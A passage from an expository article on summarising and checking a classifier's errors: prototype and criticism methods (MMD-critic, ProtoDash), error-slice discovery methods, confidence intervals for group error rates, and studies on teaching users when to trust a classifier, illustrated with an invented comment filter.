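MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues introduced to find prototypes and criticisms together, compares the distribution of the prototypes in the embedding space with that of the errors. It selects prototypes so that they are dense where the errors are dense. It needs a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that converts distance into similarity. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two errors, the similarity is 1 at d = 0, about 0.61 at d = 1, about 0.14 at d = 2, and practically 0 at d = 8.

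The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart the distributions are. For n errors x and m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs, including pairs of an item with itself. The first part does not depend on the prototypes. The middle part lowers the discrepancy when prototypes resemble many errors, and the last part raises it when prototypes resemble each other. The discrepancy is zero if the prototypes are the whole list. MMD-critic searches greedily, adding at each step the error that lowers MMD² most.

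For the five errors, k-medoids and MMD-critic rank the candidates for a single prototype differently:

| Position of error | Total distance to all errors | Total similarity to all errors | MMD² as sole prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 21 | 2.21 | **0.47** |
| 2 | **20** | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 28 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 31 | 1.61 | 0.71 |

MMD-critic picks 1, the middle of the larger cluster. The errors at 10 and 11 have no effect on the choice between 0, 1 and 2 because their similarity to all three is almost zero.

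This result depends on the kernel's width. With a kernel ten times as wide, exp(−d²/200), the distant errors affect the choice again and MMD-critic picks 2, as k-medoids does. There is no agreed way to set the width for error lists. Kim and colleagues left the kernel's effect and ways to choose the number of prototypes to future work.

#### Finding the criticisms

Once it has prototypes, MMD-critic looks for places where they represent the errors badly. The *witness function* measures the mismatch at any point x:

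f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ).

The witness value at x is the average similarity of x to the errors minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the errors around x and negative where they over-represent them. With 1 as the only prototype, the witness value at both 10 and 11 is 1.61/5 − 0, or about 0.32. At 0 and 2 it is 0.35 − 0.61, or about −0.26. The first criticism is therefore 10 or 11.

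The method ranks criticisms by the absolute value of their witness values and adds a term, log det K, that penalises criticisms for resembling each other (K is the table of similarities between them). If 10 is the first criticism, the second is 0 or 2, because 11 is too similar to 10. But the prototypes already over-represent 0 and 2, so users would not learn about a missing kind of error from seeing either one. Developers who want criticisms to reveal missing kinds of error could change the published method to search only positive witness values.

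Adding a second prototype changes which errors count as criticisms. MMD-critic picks the comment at 10 or 11 as the second prototype. With prototypes at 1 and 10, the witness value at 11 falls to about 0.02, and the largest values are about 0.05, at 0 and 2. So the comment at 10 is the clearest criticism when the list has room for one prototype, but becomes a prototype when there is room for two.

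#### The 63% guarantee

MMD-critic's search is greedy, so it cannot undo an early choice. With three prototypes, it keeps 1 and 10 and adds 0 or 2, for an MMD² of 0.083. The best three are 0, 2 and 10, with an MMD² of 0.041, but choosing them would require dropping 1. PAM's SWAP stage can make this kind of correction.

Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the greedy result is still worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. They measure it by J, the constant first part of the formula minus MMD². The proof needs J to be *monotone*, so that it never falls when the set grows, and *submodular*, so that each addition helps less the larger the set already is. Four conditions on the kernel are meant to ensure this:

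- No similarity is negative.
- Every error has the same positive similarity k* to itself.
- Each error's similarity to itself exceeds the sum of its similarities to all the others.
- No two different errors have a similarity above k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

For five errors and k* = 1, the last limit is 1/162. Neighbouring errors in the example have a similarity of 0.61, about a hundred times the limit. For the invented filter's 270 false positives, the limit is about one in 20 million, so every pair would have to be nearly six kernel widths apart. With a kernel that narrow, the errors would have almost no similarity to one another, and any error would be about as good a prototype as any other. Xplique states that the Gaussian kernel meets the condition, but that is true only if the kernel is narrow enough.

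The guarantee also fails for the first prototype. J is 0 with no prototypes. With one, it is 2/n times that error's total similarity, minus 1. The third condition keeps that total below 2, so adding the first prototype makes J negative for any list of four or more errors. At best, the 63% applies to the improvement made after that addition. These failures don't make MMD-critic a bad method, but the guarantee isn't a good reason to choose it for an error list.

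Kim and colleagues classified new digits using the prototypes each method selected. MMD-critic did as well as k-medoids and set cover, or slightly better, and its advantage was greatest with only a few prototypes. Prototypes that classify well don't necessarily teach people well, and they also ran a small pilot study with human participants.

### ProtoDash

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal weight, even if one represents a hundred errors and another represents ten. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight of its own, which can't be negative. Their objective is to maximise

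l(w) = Σⱼ wⱼ μⱼ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where μⱼ is the average similarity of prototype j to all the errors. At each step the algorithm adds the candidate with the steepest gradient, meaning the one whose weight would raise the objective fastest from zero. It then recalculates all the weights.

In the five-error example, the first gradients are the average similarities. The highest is 0.44, at 1, and the best weight for 1 is also 0.44. Once ProtoDash adds 1 with that weight, the gradient is 0.32 at 10 and 11 and 0.08 at 0 and 2, so it next adds 10 or 11, with a weight of 0.32. The weights need not sum to 1, but dividing each by their total gives 58% and 42%, close to the clusters' actual shares of 60% and 40%. These percentages could appear beside the prototypes to show roughly how much of the error list each one represents, but they would not show how often the classifier gets similar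 inputs right.

ProtoDash can also select prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In one experiment, Gurumoorthy and colleagues selected prototypes from a mixed pool of 1,500 digits to represent target sets in which a single digit was increasingly common. When the target contained only that digit, ProtoDash selected it almost exclusively, while k-medoids and MMD-critic still made the same mixed selection. With no imbalance, k-medoids did slightly better. If the developers of the invented filter were allowed to show users only some comments, they could select prototypes from those comments to represent the full list of errors.

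ProtoDash has a guarantee for any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian. The guaranteed fraction varies with the data because its formula contains the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of tables of similarities. Near-duplicate errors push both the smallest eigenvalue and the guaranteed fraction towards zero. Removing pasted copies before selection therefore improves the guarantee as well as helping the reader.

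### How many prototypes to keep

Users of k-medoids and MMD-critic normally choose the number of prototypes in advance. They often plot the objective against the number of prototypes and stop where the curve flattens. In the five-error example, the k-medoids total falls from 20 with one prototype to 3 with two and 2 with three, while MMD² falls from 0.47 to 0.09 and 0.08. Both curves flatten after two prototypes, matching the number of clusters.

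Other methods stop automatically at a threshold the user sets, which is a less visible choice than the number of prototypes. ProtoDash can stop when the next prototype would improve the objective by less than a chosen amount. In the example, the gains are 0.098, 0.052 and 0.013, so a minimum of 0.02 would give two prototypes. The method of Tan and colleagues keeps splitting a class until every member is sufficiently similar to a prototype.

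An automatic rule can also produce a list far too long to read. Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose the number of prototypes by finding the point where further gains became small. This gave 10 prototypes for each of 40 health questionnaires, about 200 for handwritten digits and about 1.5 million for a retailer's customers. The number of error prototypes is limited by how many people will read and remember, so small gains can only be a reason to stop sooner. If the gains are still large at that limit, the list leaves out important kinds of error, but a few criticisms can show users what some of them look like.

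### When to use which method

All four methods work from the examples alone and contain no model of what a reader will infer from them, unlike some methods designed for teaching. They differ mainly in what they count as representative:

| Method | What it favours | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | Errors with a low total distance to the rest | A first summary of a list, with any distance measure | Isolated errors pull on the result, and correct decisions play no part |
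| Set cover, adapted to errors | Errors with many other errors and few correct decisions nearby | A short list of warnings, when labelled correct decisions are available | Sensitive to the radius and the cost per prototype |
| MMD-critic | Errors from the densest parts of the list, plus criticisms | Finding out what a short list leaves out | Sensitive to kernel width, and the 63% guarantee rarely applies |
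| ProtoDash | The same dense parts, with a weight for each prototype | Kinds of error of very unequal size, or prototypes drawn from a different dataset | Users may mistake a weight for an error rate |

Adapted set cover is the best starting point for the invented filter, because the developers have labels for all 10,000 comments and the other three methods would readily select friendly swearing, which the filter handles correctly nine times in ten. A platform that has checked only its errors can't calculate the penalty this method needs. It could start with k-medoids and treat each medoid as a candidate until someone has labelled a sample of similar comments, or it could use error-aware clustering, which groups correct and incorrect decisions together. With any method, developers should repeat the selection using a second embedding. If a kind of error has a prototype in only one list, they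 should read more errors of that kind before deciding whether to keep the prototype.

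## Checking whether inputs like a prototype are often misclassified

An input can resemble a classifier's typical errors and still usually be classified correctly. Affectionate insults are typical of the invented filter's false positives, but the filter misclassifies only one in ten of them. Harmless comments with medical terms are less typical of its false positives but much more likely to be misclassified.

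### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues measure the two properties separately. A group's *coverage* is its share of all the errors, and its error ratio is, as before, its wrong answers divided by its right ones. The error ratio is easy to mistake for a rate. An error ratio of r corresponds to a group error rate of r / (1 + r), so a ratio of 0.33 means one wrong answer in four, 0.5 means one in three, and 1 means one in two. For the invented filter, with coverage calculated separately for each list of errors, the figures are:

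| Invented filter | Coverage | Error ratio | Group error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting someone else's abuse | 44% of false positives | 0.67 | 40% |
| Friendly swearing | 33% of false positives | 0.11 | 10% |
| Medical terms | 11% of false positives | 3.00 | 75% |
| Coded insults | 44% of false negatives | 2.33 | 70% |
| Sarcasm | 31% of false negatives | 0.50 | 33% |
| Minority dialect | 6% of false negatives | 1.00 | 50% |

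Neither measure is enough alone. The group "all comments" has 100% coverage but an error ratio of only 0.045, while a single misclassified comment, treated as its own group, has an infinite error ratio but almost no coverage. With Stringham and colleagues' minimum ratio of 0.5, two kinds of false positive qualify for a warning and together cover 56% of the list. All three kinds of false negative qualify, though sarcasm barely does, and together they cover 81%.

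Real models have groups of inputs that pass this test, but the number varies by model. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the curriculum standard each one tests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one standard did, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. On a set of harder mathematics questions, GPT-3.5-turbo did poorly in all five subjects, so the only sensible warning was not to use it for that kind of mathematics. Both models are now several generations old.

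Other researchers compare a group with the rest of the data instead of setting a fixed limit. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) counts a feature as an error attribute if the classifier's error rate is much higher with the feature than without it. The choice of comparison can determine whether a borderline group qualifies. The invented filter misses 33% of sarcastic abuse, 16% of all abuse and 13% of abuse that isn't sarcastic. If a group's error rate must be at least 20 percentage points higher, sarcastic abuse qualifies when compared with other abuse but not when compared with all abuse. Friendly swearing doesn't qualify under either comparison, although its error rate is more than three times the average for harmless comments.

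All these rates assume that the true class is known, but a moderator looking at a flagged comment doesn't know it yet. Suppose the test set also contained 40 abusive comments with medical terms, and the filter flagged 35 of them. Then 30 of the 65 flagged comments with medical terms would be false positives, so a flag on such a comment would be wrong 46% of the time. Developers need the 75% false positive rate to find the weakness, but a warning for moderators should give the 46%.

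### Clustering right and wrong decisions together

Several methods automate the sorting and counting that the invented filter's developers did by hand. *VISLIX* first clusters the errors, then adds correct decisions to each group. It calculates the average distance from each error in the group to the nearest other error, and adds any correct decision that lies within that distance of any member. For example, if the errors are at 0, 1 and 2 and the correct decisions are at 1.5, 2.8 and 4, the average distance is 1, so the first two correct decisions join and the group's error rate is three in five. If the three errors were pasted copies of one comment, the average distance would be zero, so no correct decision could join and the classifier would seem to fail every time.

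*Error-aware clustering* uses right and wrong decisions from the start. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method of this type with three steps:

1. Embed every input with CLIP or a similar model.
2. Fit a mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters. Members of a cluster should have similar embeddings, and also similar true labels and similar predictions. Domino returns the clusters in which predictions and true labels differ most.
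3. Describe each cluster with the phrases whose embeddings match it best.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, proposed a simpler method, PlaneSpot. It works on one true class at a time, such as all the harmless comments. For each input, it compresses the classifier's last hidden layer to two numbers and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. A mixture model then clusters these points, and PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. If the clusters matched the invented kinds exactly, quoted abuse would rank first among the false positives with 0.40 × 120 = 48, followed by medical terms with 22.5, and friendly swearing would drop to third with 9.

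The weight w controls how strongly the classifier's success or failure affects the clusters. If two harmless comments are alike in the first two numbers but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.2, the third number puts them 0.7 apart when w = 1. With w = 0.025, the value that Johnson and colleagues used, the difference is less than 0.02, so the two probably stay in the same cluster. A large w could split friendly swearing into one cluster of 90 wrong decisions and another of 810 right ones. The first cluster would have an error rate of 100%, and anyone who described it as "friendly swearing" would greatly overestimate the error rate for such comments, which is 10%. Plumb and colleagues warn of the same mistake with a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such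 photographs.

### Alternatives to mixture models

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* replaces the clusters with a network in which each input has links to its nearest neighbours. The method gives every input a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ sᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ qᵢⱼ.

Lᵢ is the classifier's loss on input i, a measure of how wrong it was. qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. The first part favours misclassified inputs and the second favours inputs with many links to each other, so the group can include a correctly classified input if it has many links to the other members. The user sets the maximum size of the group. To find a second group, the user removes the first one and runs the method again.

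In a test on online comments, the classifier correctly labelled 90.9% of the non-toxic comments overall, but only 60.8% of those in the group this method found. Its accuracy was 87.9% on Domino's group and 96.5% on PlaneSpot's, so a warning about PlaneSpot's group would have led moderators to distrust the classifier on comments it handled unusually well. Among toxic comments, its accuracy was 25.2% on the new method's group, against 61.2% overall. Many comments in that group were toxic despite taking a positive attitude towards minority groups. That description is based on ChatGPT's comparison of ten comments from the group with ten other toxic comments, followed by a manual check.

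*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes inputs before grouping them, reversing the usual order. A language model that can process images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, then tags every image with a value for each attribute. The program measures the classifier's performance on every combination of tags that at least ten images share. It counts a combination as an error group if performance on it is at least 0.2 below the overall figure, but drops any combination on which the classifier does better than on the broader group containing it. Because the tags don't depend on whether the classifier was right, the error rate is measured on all tagged members of the group rather than a selection of its failures.

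The drawback is that, with so many combinations, some will look like error groups by chance. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error groups for one classifier on photographs of five kinds of bear. A classifier that is right 78% of the time on every kind of input will still get five or fewer right in about one in 20 groups of ten, which is few enough to count as an error group. Chen and colleagues note that results from larger groups are more likely to hold for new data. They also tested combinations absent from their validation data, formed by replacing one tag of a known error group with the most similar alternative. Accuracy on 100 such groups of bear photographs was 7.6% below the overall level, so some of the weaknesses extended to similar kinds of input.

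*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts features that people can name, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those features alone. CB-SLICE clusters the errors by the features most responsible for them, so its descriptions come from the model's own intermediate predictions. For example, it found land birds that the model had classified as water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. The method also needs labelled features. These requirements rule out most existing filters unless their developers add a layer that predicts such features. Because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, it can explain a kind of failure but doesn't show how often that failure happens.

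### How well the methods find known weaknesses

Researchers usually compare discovery methods by planting weaknesses in classifiers and counting how many each method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which a kind of input was rare in training, was often mislabeled, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied its class. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

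The usual measure is *precision at ten*, the share of a discovered group's ten most representative members that belong to the planted group. It doesn't measure how much of the planted group the method found. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers avoid measuring this because a method may split one true group into several or merge several into one, so the result depends on the rule for matching discovered groups to true ones. Under Plumb and colleagues' rule, a weakness counts as found if the returned groups that each have at least 80% of their members inside it together contain at least 80% of it. For real photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

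The first two rows of the table show their results, and the other rows show those from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* on 886 of the cases in Domino's benchmark. Spotlight is an earlier method that searches for regions where the classifier's loss is high.

| Planted weaknesses | Measure | Domino | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Share found | 64% | 88% | 79% | – |
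| Real photographs | Share found | 38% | 48% | 14% | – |
| Misleading correlations | Precision at ten | 36.2% | 26.1% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Rare kinds | Precision at ten | 52.5% | 18.1% | 28.7% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | Precision at ten | 51.7% | 29.4% | 43.2% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot is first in the two rows from the paper that introduced it and last in the other three. Each paper's own method does best in its comparison, so none of these results is a safe basis for choosing a method for comments. Plumb and colleagues' results on what makes weaknesses hard to find may be more useful. All four methods they tested found fewer weaknesses when a classifier had several, often because the methods merged separate weaknesses, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined groups. The invented filter has six kinds of frequent error, some of them narrow, so results from a benchmark with one weakness per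 classifier would overstate how well a method would work on this filter.

A planted group may not warrant a warning either. One common benchmark tests whether classifiers can tell land birds from water birds, and treats land birds photographed over water as a known weakness. CB-SLICE reached a precision at ten of 0.83 on this benchmark, compared with 0.62 for Domino on the same model. But Konforti and colleagues report that about 80% of the land birds over water were classified correctly, which is an error ratio of 0.25, half of what Stringham and colleagues require.

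### What people conclude from a group of errors

Even when a group of errors is well chosen, someone still has to work out what its members have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The errors were everyday photographs in which the classifier failed to detect an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four groups, making 40 in total. The researchers added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline.

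Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the errors outlined in red. Three students saw each set, and none knew which method had produced it. The students described a kind of photograph on which they thought the classifier did badly, and marked which of the 20 fitted the description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To test the hypotheses, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by their similarity to the description, then picked up to 40 that actually matched it. They compared the classifier's detection rate on these with its rate on 100 photographs that CLIP had retrieved using the object's name alone. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the rate on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower. They couldn't find 15 matching photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test. The students were right about 70 of these,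 or 51%.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The 35% for random errors still means people can find some real weaknesses just by looking through an unsorted sample of mistakes. The study was small, and its test may have been lenient because the matching photographs came from the same test set as the groups. Some of the images that suggested a hypothesis could therefore have later counted in its favour.

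The students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, but this ease did not indicate that their hypotheses were correct. Among hypotheses about those groups, the correlation between correctness and the number of fitting photographs was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the methods search for errors, and so can return an unrepresentative selection from a kind of photograph that the classifier usually handles well.

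The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 groups, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Several students said they wanted to see more photographs, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to check how good a description was. Showing examples that fit the description but were classified correctly would allow that check, and this is easy to do with comments.

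### Recovering known failure patterns automatically

Language models can write the descriptions instead of people. Stringham and colleagues tested this on groups known to have an error ratio of at least 0.5, such as the curriculum standards on which GPT-3.5-turbo did badly. Four methods described these groups without access to their labels. A language model then scored the best match for each known group from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). On a sample that a person also scored, the model's scores and the person's differed by 0.05 on average.

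| Method | What it uses | Lowest and highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | All the wrong answers at once | 2.9 to 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Mapper graphs | A network of overlapping clusters | 1.7 to 4.5 | 3.2 |
| D5 | Wrong answers contrasted with right ones | 2.4 to 3.4 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters, with descriptions refined by counterexamples | 2.4 to 3.1 | 2.9 |

The scores cover up to seven combinations of model and dataset. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and found that those scoring 4 were generally detailed enough, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead. By that standard, clustering with IntegrAI never produced descriptions good enough to teach from, and asking a model what the errors had in common came closest. Giving the methods the written reasoning behind each wrong answer helped in some cases and hurt in others. Sometimes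 it led to vague descriptions about how many steps a problem needed.

The test only measures whether a method can name groups already known to be error-prone, with no penalty for also naming groups on which the model does well. This may explain why the direct prompt beat D5, even though D5 also saw the right answers. Applied to the invented filter's 270 false positives, direct prompting would probably produce both friendly swearing and medical terms. It is a good way to get candidate descriptions, but each one then needs to be measured separately.

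### Measuring the error rate on fresh inputs

A description of an error group is a hypothesis, whoever or whatever wrote it. Developers can test it in four steps:

1. Write the description so precisely that two people would agree on which comments fit. "Comments with medical terms" leaves it open whether "you make me sick" counts. "Comments that name a symptom, body part or treatment in its medical sense" is clearer.
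2. Collect fresh comments that fit, regardless of what the filter decided about them.
3. Have people label each one as harmless or abusive without seeing the filter's output.
4. Count the filter's errors on the relevant class, and calculate the group error rate with a confidence interval.

Developers need to test the hypothesis on new comments because they used the old ones to form it. When they search through many possible groups, they will tend to pick those in which the filter happened to make more errors than usual, and part of that excess will disappear in new data. If no new comments are available, developers can split the test set before they begin, using one half to find groups and the other to measure their error rates. This works for friendly swearing, which has 900 harmless examples, but leaves only about 20 examples with medical terms to measure.

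Comments need to be collected "regardless of what the filter decided" because every harmless comment among the flagged ones is a false positive, so searching only those would give every group an error rate of 100%. A random sample of all comments avoids this, but moderators would have to read many comments to find enough from a rare group. At the invented test set's rate, they would have to read about 10,000 to find 40 harmless ones with medical terms.

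A keyword or embedding search is faster, but it may find unusually easy or difficult examples. When Johnson and colleagues searched for photographs of broccoli with CLIP, the classifier detected the broccoli in 88% of the top 100 results but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. They suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. In a small comparison of two ways to search with CLIP, the classifier's accuracy on photographs that matched the descriptions was 47% for those found one way and 30% for those found the other way. Developers should therefore search in at least two ways and compare the results. They can also compare the group with a control sample found by the same kind of search, as Johnson and colleagues did.

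Another option is to train a second, small classifier to recognise members of the group. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried this on online comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. Annotators labelled mainly the comments that the small classifier was least sure about. For comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough for 85.8% accuracy. Groups with recognisable vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups based on readers' reactions. However, accuracy is a weak measure for a rare group, because a classifier that finds no members can still score highly. The comments labelled during training are also a poor sample for measuring the error rate, because the procedure favoured comments that were hard to classify.

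Suppose the developers have found 40 fresh harmless comments with friendly swearing, and the filter wrongly flags four. The observed error rate is 10%, but another 40 comments could easily give a different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n comments, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For samples of 40 in which the filter errs at the same rates as before, this gives:

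| Invented filter, fresh harmless comments | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| Quoting someone else's abuse | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Medical terms | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

With a threshold of one in three, 40 comments are enough to reject the prototype for friendly swearing and accept the one for medical terms. They aren't enough to decide on quoted abuse, because its interval includes the threshold. If the observed rate stayed at 40%, the developers would need about 200 comments for the whole interval to lie above one in three. The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for a biased search or wrong labels.

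A group that fails the test may contain a smaller one that would pass. For example, the filter may correctly allow most friendly swearing but often flag it when the comment names another user. The developers can look for a pattern like this by comparing the four wrongly flagged comments with the 36 that the filter let through. A narrower description based on those 40 comments is a new hypothesis, and the developers need another fresh sample to test it.

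## Teaching people from error prototypes before they use the classifier

Developers who have confirmed that a classifier is error-prone on a group of inputs still have to tell its users, preferably before they start using it. At least some users ask for this information. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know from the start where the network was strong and weak and what its designers had optimised it for, much as they know the habits of a colleague whose second opinion they seek.

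Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how their team at Google turned these requests into training slides. Precision and recall didn't help the pathologists much, because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. They wanted to know, for example, how likely they and the network each were to be overgrading a tumour that they took for grade group 2. For some kinds of difficult tissue, such as crushed samples, the developers couldn't answer until someone had labelled the data by kind. The pathologists also worried more about false negatives than false positives, because they could catch a false alarm on review but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour.

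Pathologists found one explicit rule the most useful advice: if they hesitate between grade groups 1 and 2 and the assistant chooses 1, they should consider its suggestion carefully, because pathologists tend to grade such tumours too high. The trial lasted eight weeks, with a short training reminder every week. Of the 17 pathologists who completed the final survey, nine mentioned the rule. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight 72%. Without the assistant, the two groups were nearly level, at 71% and 69%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and people who remember a rule may also pay closer attention to the assistant in general. Even so, nearly half of these specialists did not mention the rule despite weekly reminders, which is a reason to be sceptical of any plan to teach ten rules.

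### The MMD-critic pilot

Kim and colleagues ran their pilot to see whether prototypes and criticisms help people. Each question showed six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph that belonged to one of them. Four participants, all men, answered 21 questions each, the first three for practice. The examples they saw of each group varied:

| Shown for each group | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
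|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes alone | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random examples, same number | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The four participants gave 72 scored answers, or about 18 per row, so the lead of criticisms over prototypes alone is about two answers. Jitkrittum's (2017) slide presentation of the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, lists the number of participants among its open questions. The participants also had to work out what each group looked like, a task that didn't involve a classifier's errors. The pilot therefore gives weak evidence that a few well-chosen examples teach people more about a group than random ones do, and hardly any evidence about criticisms.

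### Choosing examples for a particular learner

Unlike MMD-critic and the other selection methods described earlier, the method in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) accounts for what the learner already believes. In their setting, a person either lets an automated adviser answer or answers alone. The person's initial habit of relying on the adviser is called the prior. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes one such habit: people expect an AI to be right on the inputs they find easy.

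Each lesson consists of an example, a radius around it and an action, which is either "accept the advice" or "answer yourself". The model assumes that people handle a new input as follows:

- If the input lies within the radius of one or more lessons, they follow the majority of those lessons, giving more weight to the more similar examples.
- If it lies within none, they follow their prior.

This is a nearest-neighbour rule that applies only within a limited distance. Mozannar and colleagues took the idea from research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar past experiences. They also assume that the lessons affect only people's decisions about when to rely on the adviser, not how well they do the task alone.

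The algorithm needs labelled inputs, the adviser's answers to them and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. It starts with no lessons. At each step, it tries every example with every possible radius and adds the combination that most reduces the errors the person and the adviser would make together.

For instance, suppose that moderators normally accept the invented filter's decisions, and that when they judge harmless comments themselves, they wrongly call 15% of them abusive. If each radius takes in exactly one kind of comment, and we count harmless comments only, the lesson "judge these yourself" has the following effect:

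| Harmless comments (invented filter) | Errors if moderators accept the decision | Errors if they judge for themselves | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting someone else's abuse | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| Friendly swearing | 90 | 135 | −45 |
| Medical terms | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The algorithm would teach quoted abuse first and medical terms second, and would never teach friendly swearing. Adapted set cover made the same choice, but the developers had to pick its threshold of one in three. In this algorithm, the threshold follows from the moderators' own error rate, because a lesson helps only if they do better than the filter on that kind of comment.

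The method also shows two *contrasting examples* from the edge of the neighbourhood, one just inside and one just outside, to help people judge how far a lesson applies. The two examples call for opposite actions. For quoted abuse, the one inside might be a comment that quotes a threat in order to report it, while the one outside might quote a threat and applaud it, so the filter is right to flag it.

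#### What the guarantee requires

The algorithm has a setting α, the minimum share of inputs within the radius for which the lesson's action is the better one. With α = 1, the greedy choice comes with a guarantee:

L(chosen lessons) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best lessons) + (1/e) × L(no lessons),

where L is the total loss, here the number of errors. If an untaught person would make 100 errors and the best possible set of lessons would leave 40, the greedy set leaves at most 62. This is the same kind of 63% guarantee as MMD-critic's, and it holds only if the person learns as the model assumes.

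The condition α = 1 is hard to meet with realistic errors. Overruling the filter is the better action for only 40% of the harmless comments that quote abuse, so a lesson can cover the whole group only if α is 0.4 or lower. With α = 1, each lesson could cover only a small set of comments that the filter always gets wrong, and moderators might not be able to tell those comments from similar ones.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners who follow the model. After 30 examples, these learners were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than an ideal decision-maker who knows the error rates of both the learner and the classifier, compared with 16.7 points without lessons. When the algorithm had no information about which questions the learners themselves would get wrong, the gap was 13.5 points, so most of the benefit was lost. The method therefore needs records of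 people doing the task without the classifier, which a platform that has always filtered automatically may not have.

### The 2022 trial

Mozannar and colleagues then recruited 150 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI advised them. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, a much cleaner pattern than real classifiers show. The researchers chose the lessons without knowing the workers' habits or abilities, although knowing abilities had proved valuable in the simulations.

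Fifty workers studied nine teaching examples. For each one they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared the two contrasting examples, read ten words typical of the neighbourhood and wrote down a rule. A second group of 50 studied examples that the researchers had selected with LIME, a method that identifies the words with the most influence on a prediction. This group saw no contrasting examples. A third group had no teaching. Everyone then took a test of 15 questions, on eight of which the AI was wrong. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words of the given answer and those of the correct one:

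| 2022 trial | Taught | Taught with LIME | Untaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1, questions that workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1, questions that they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
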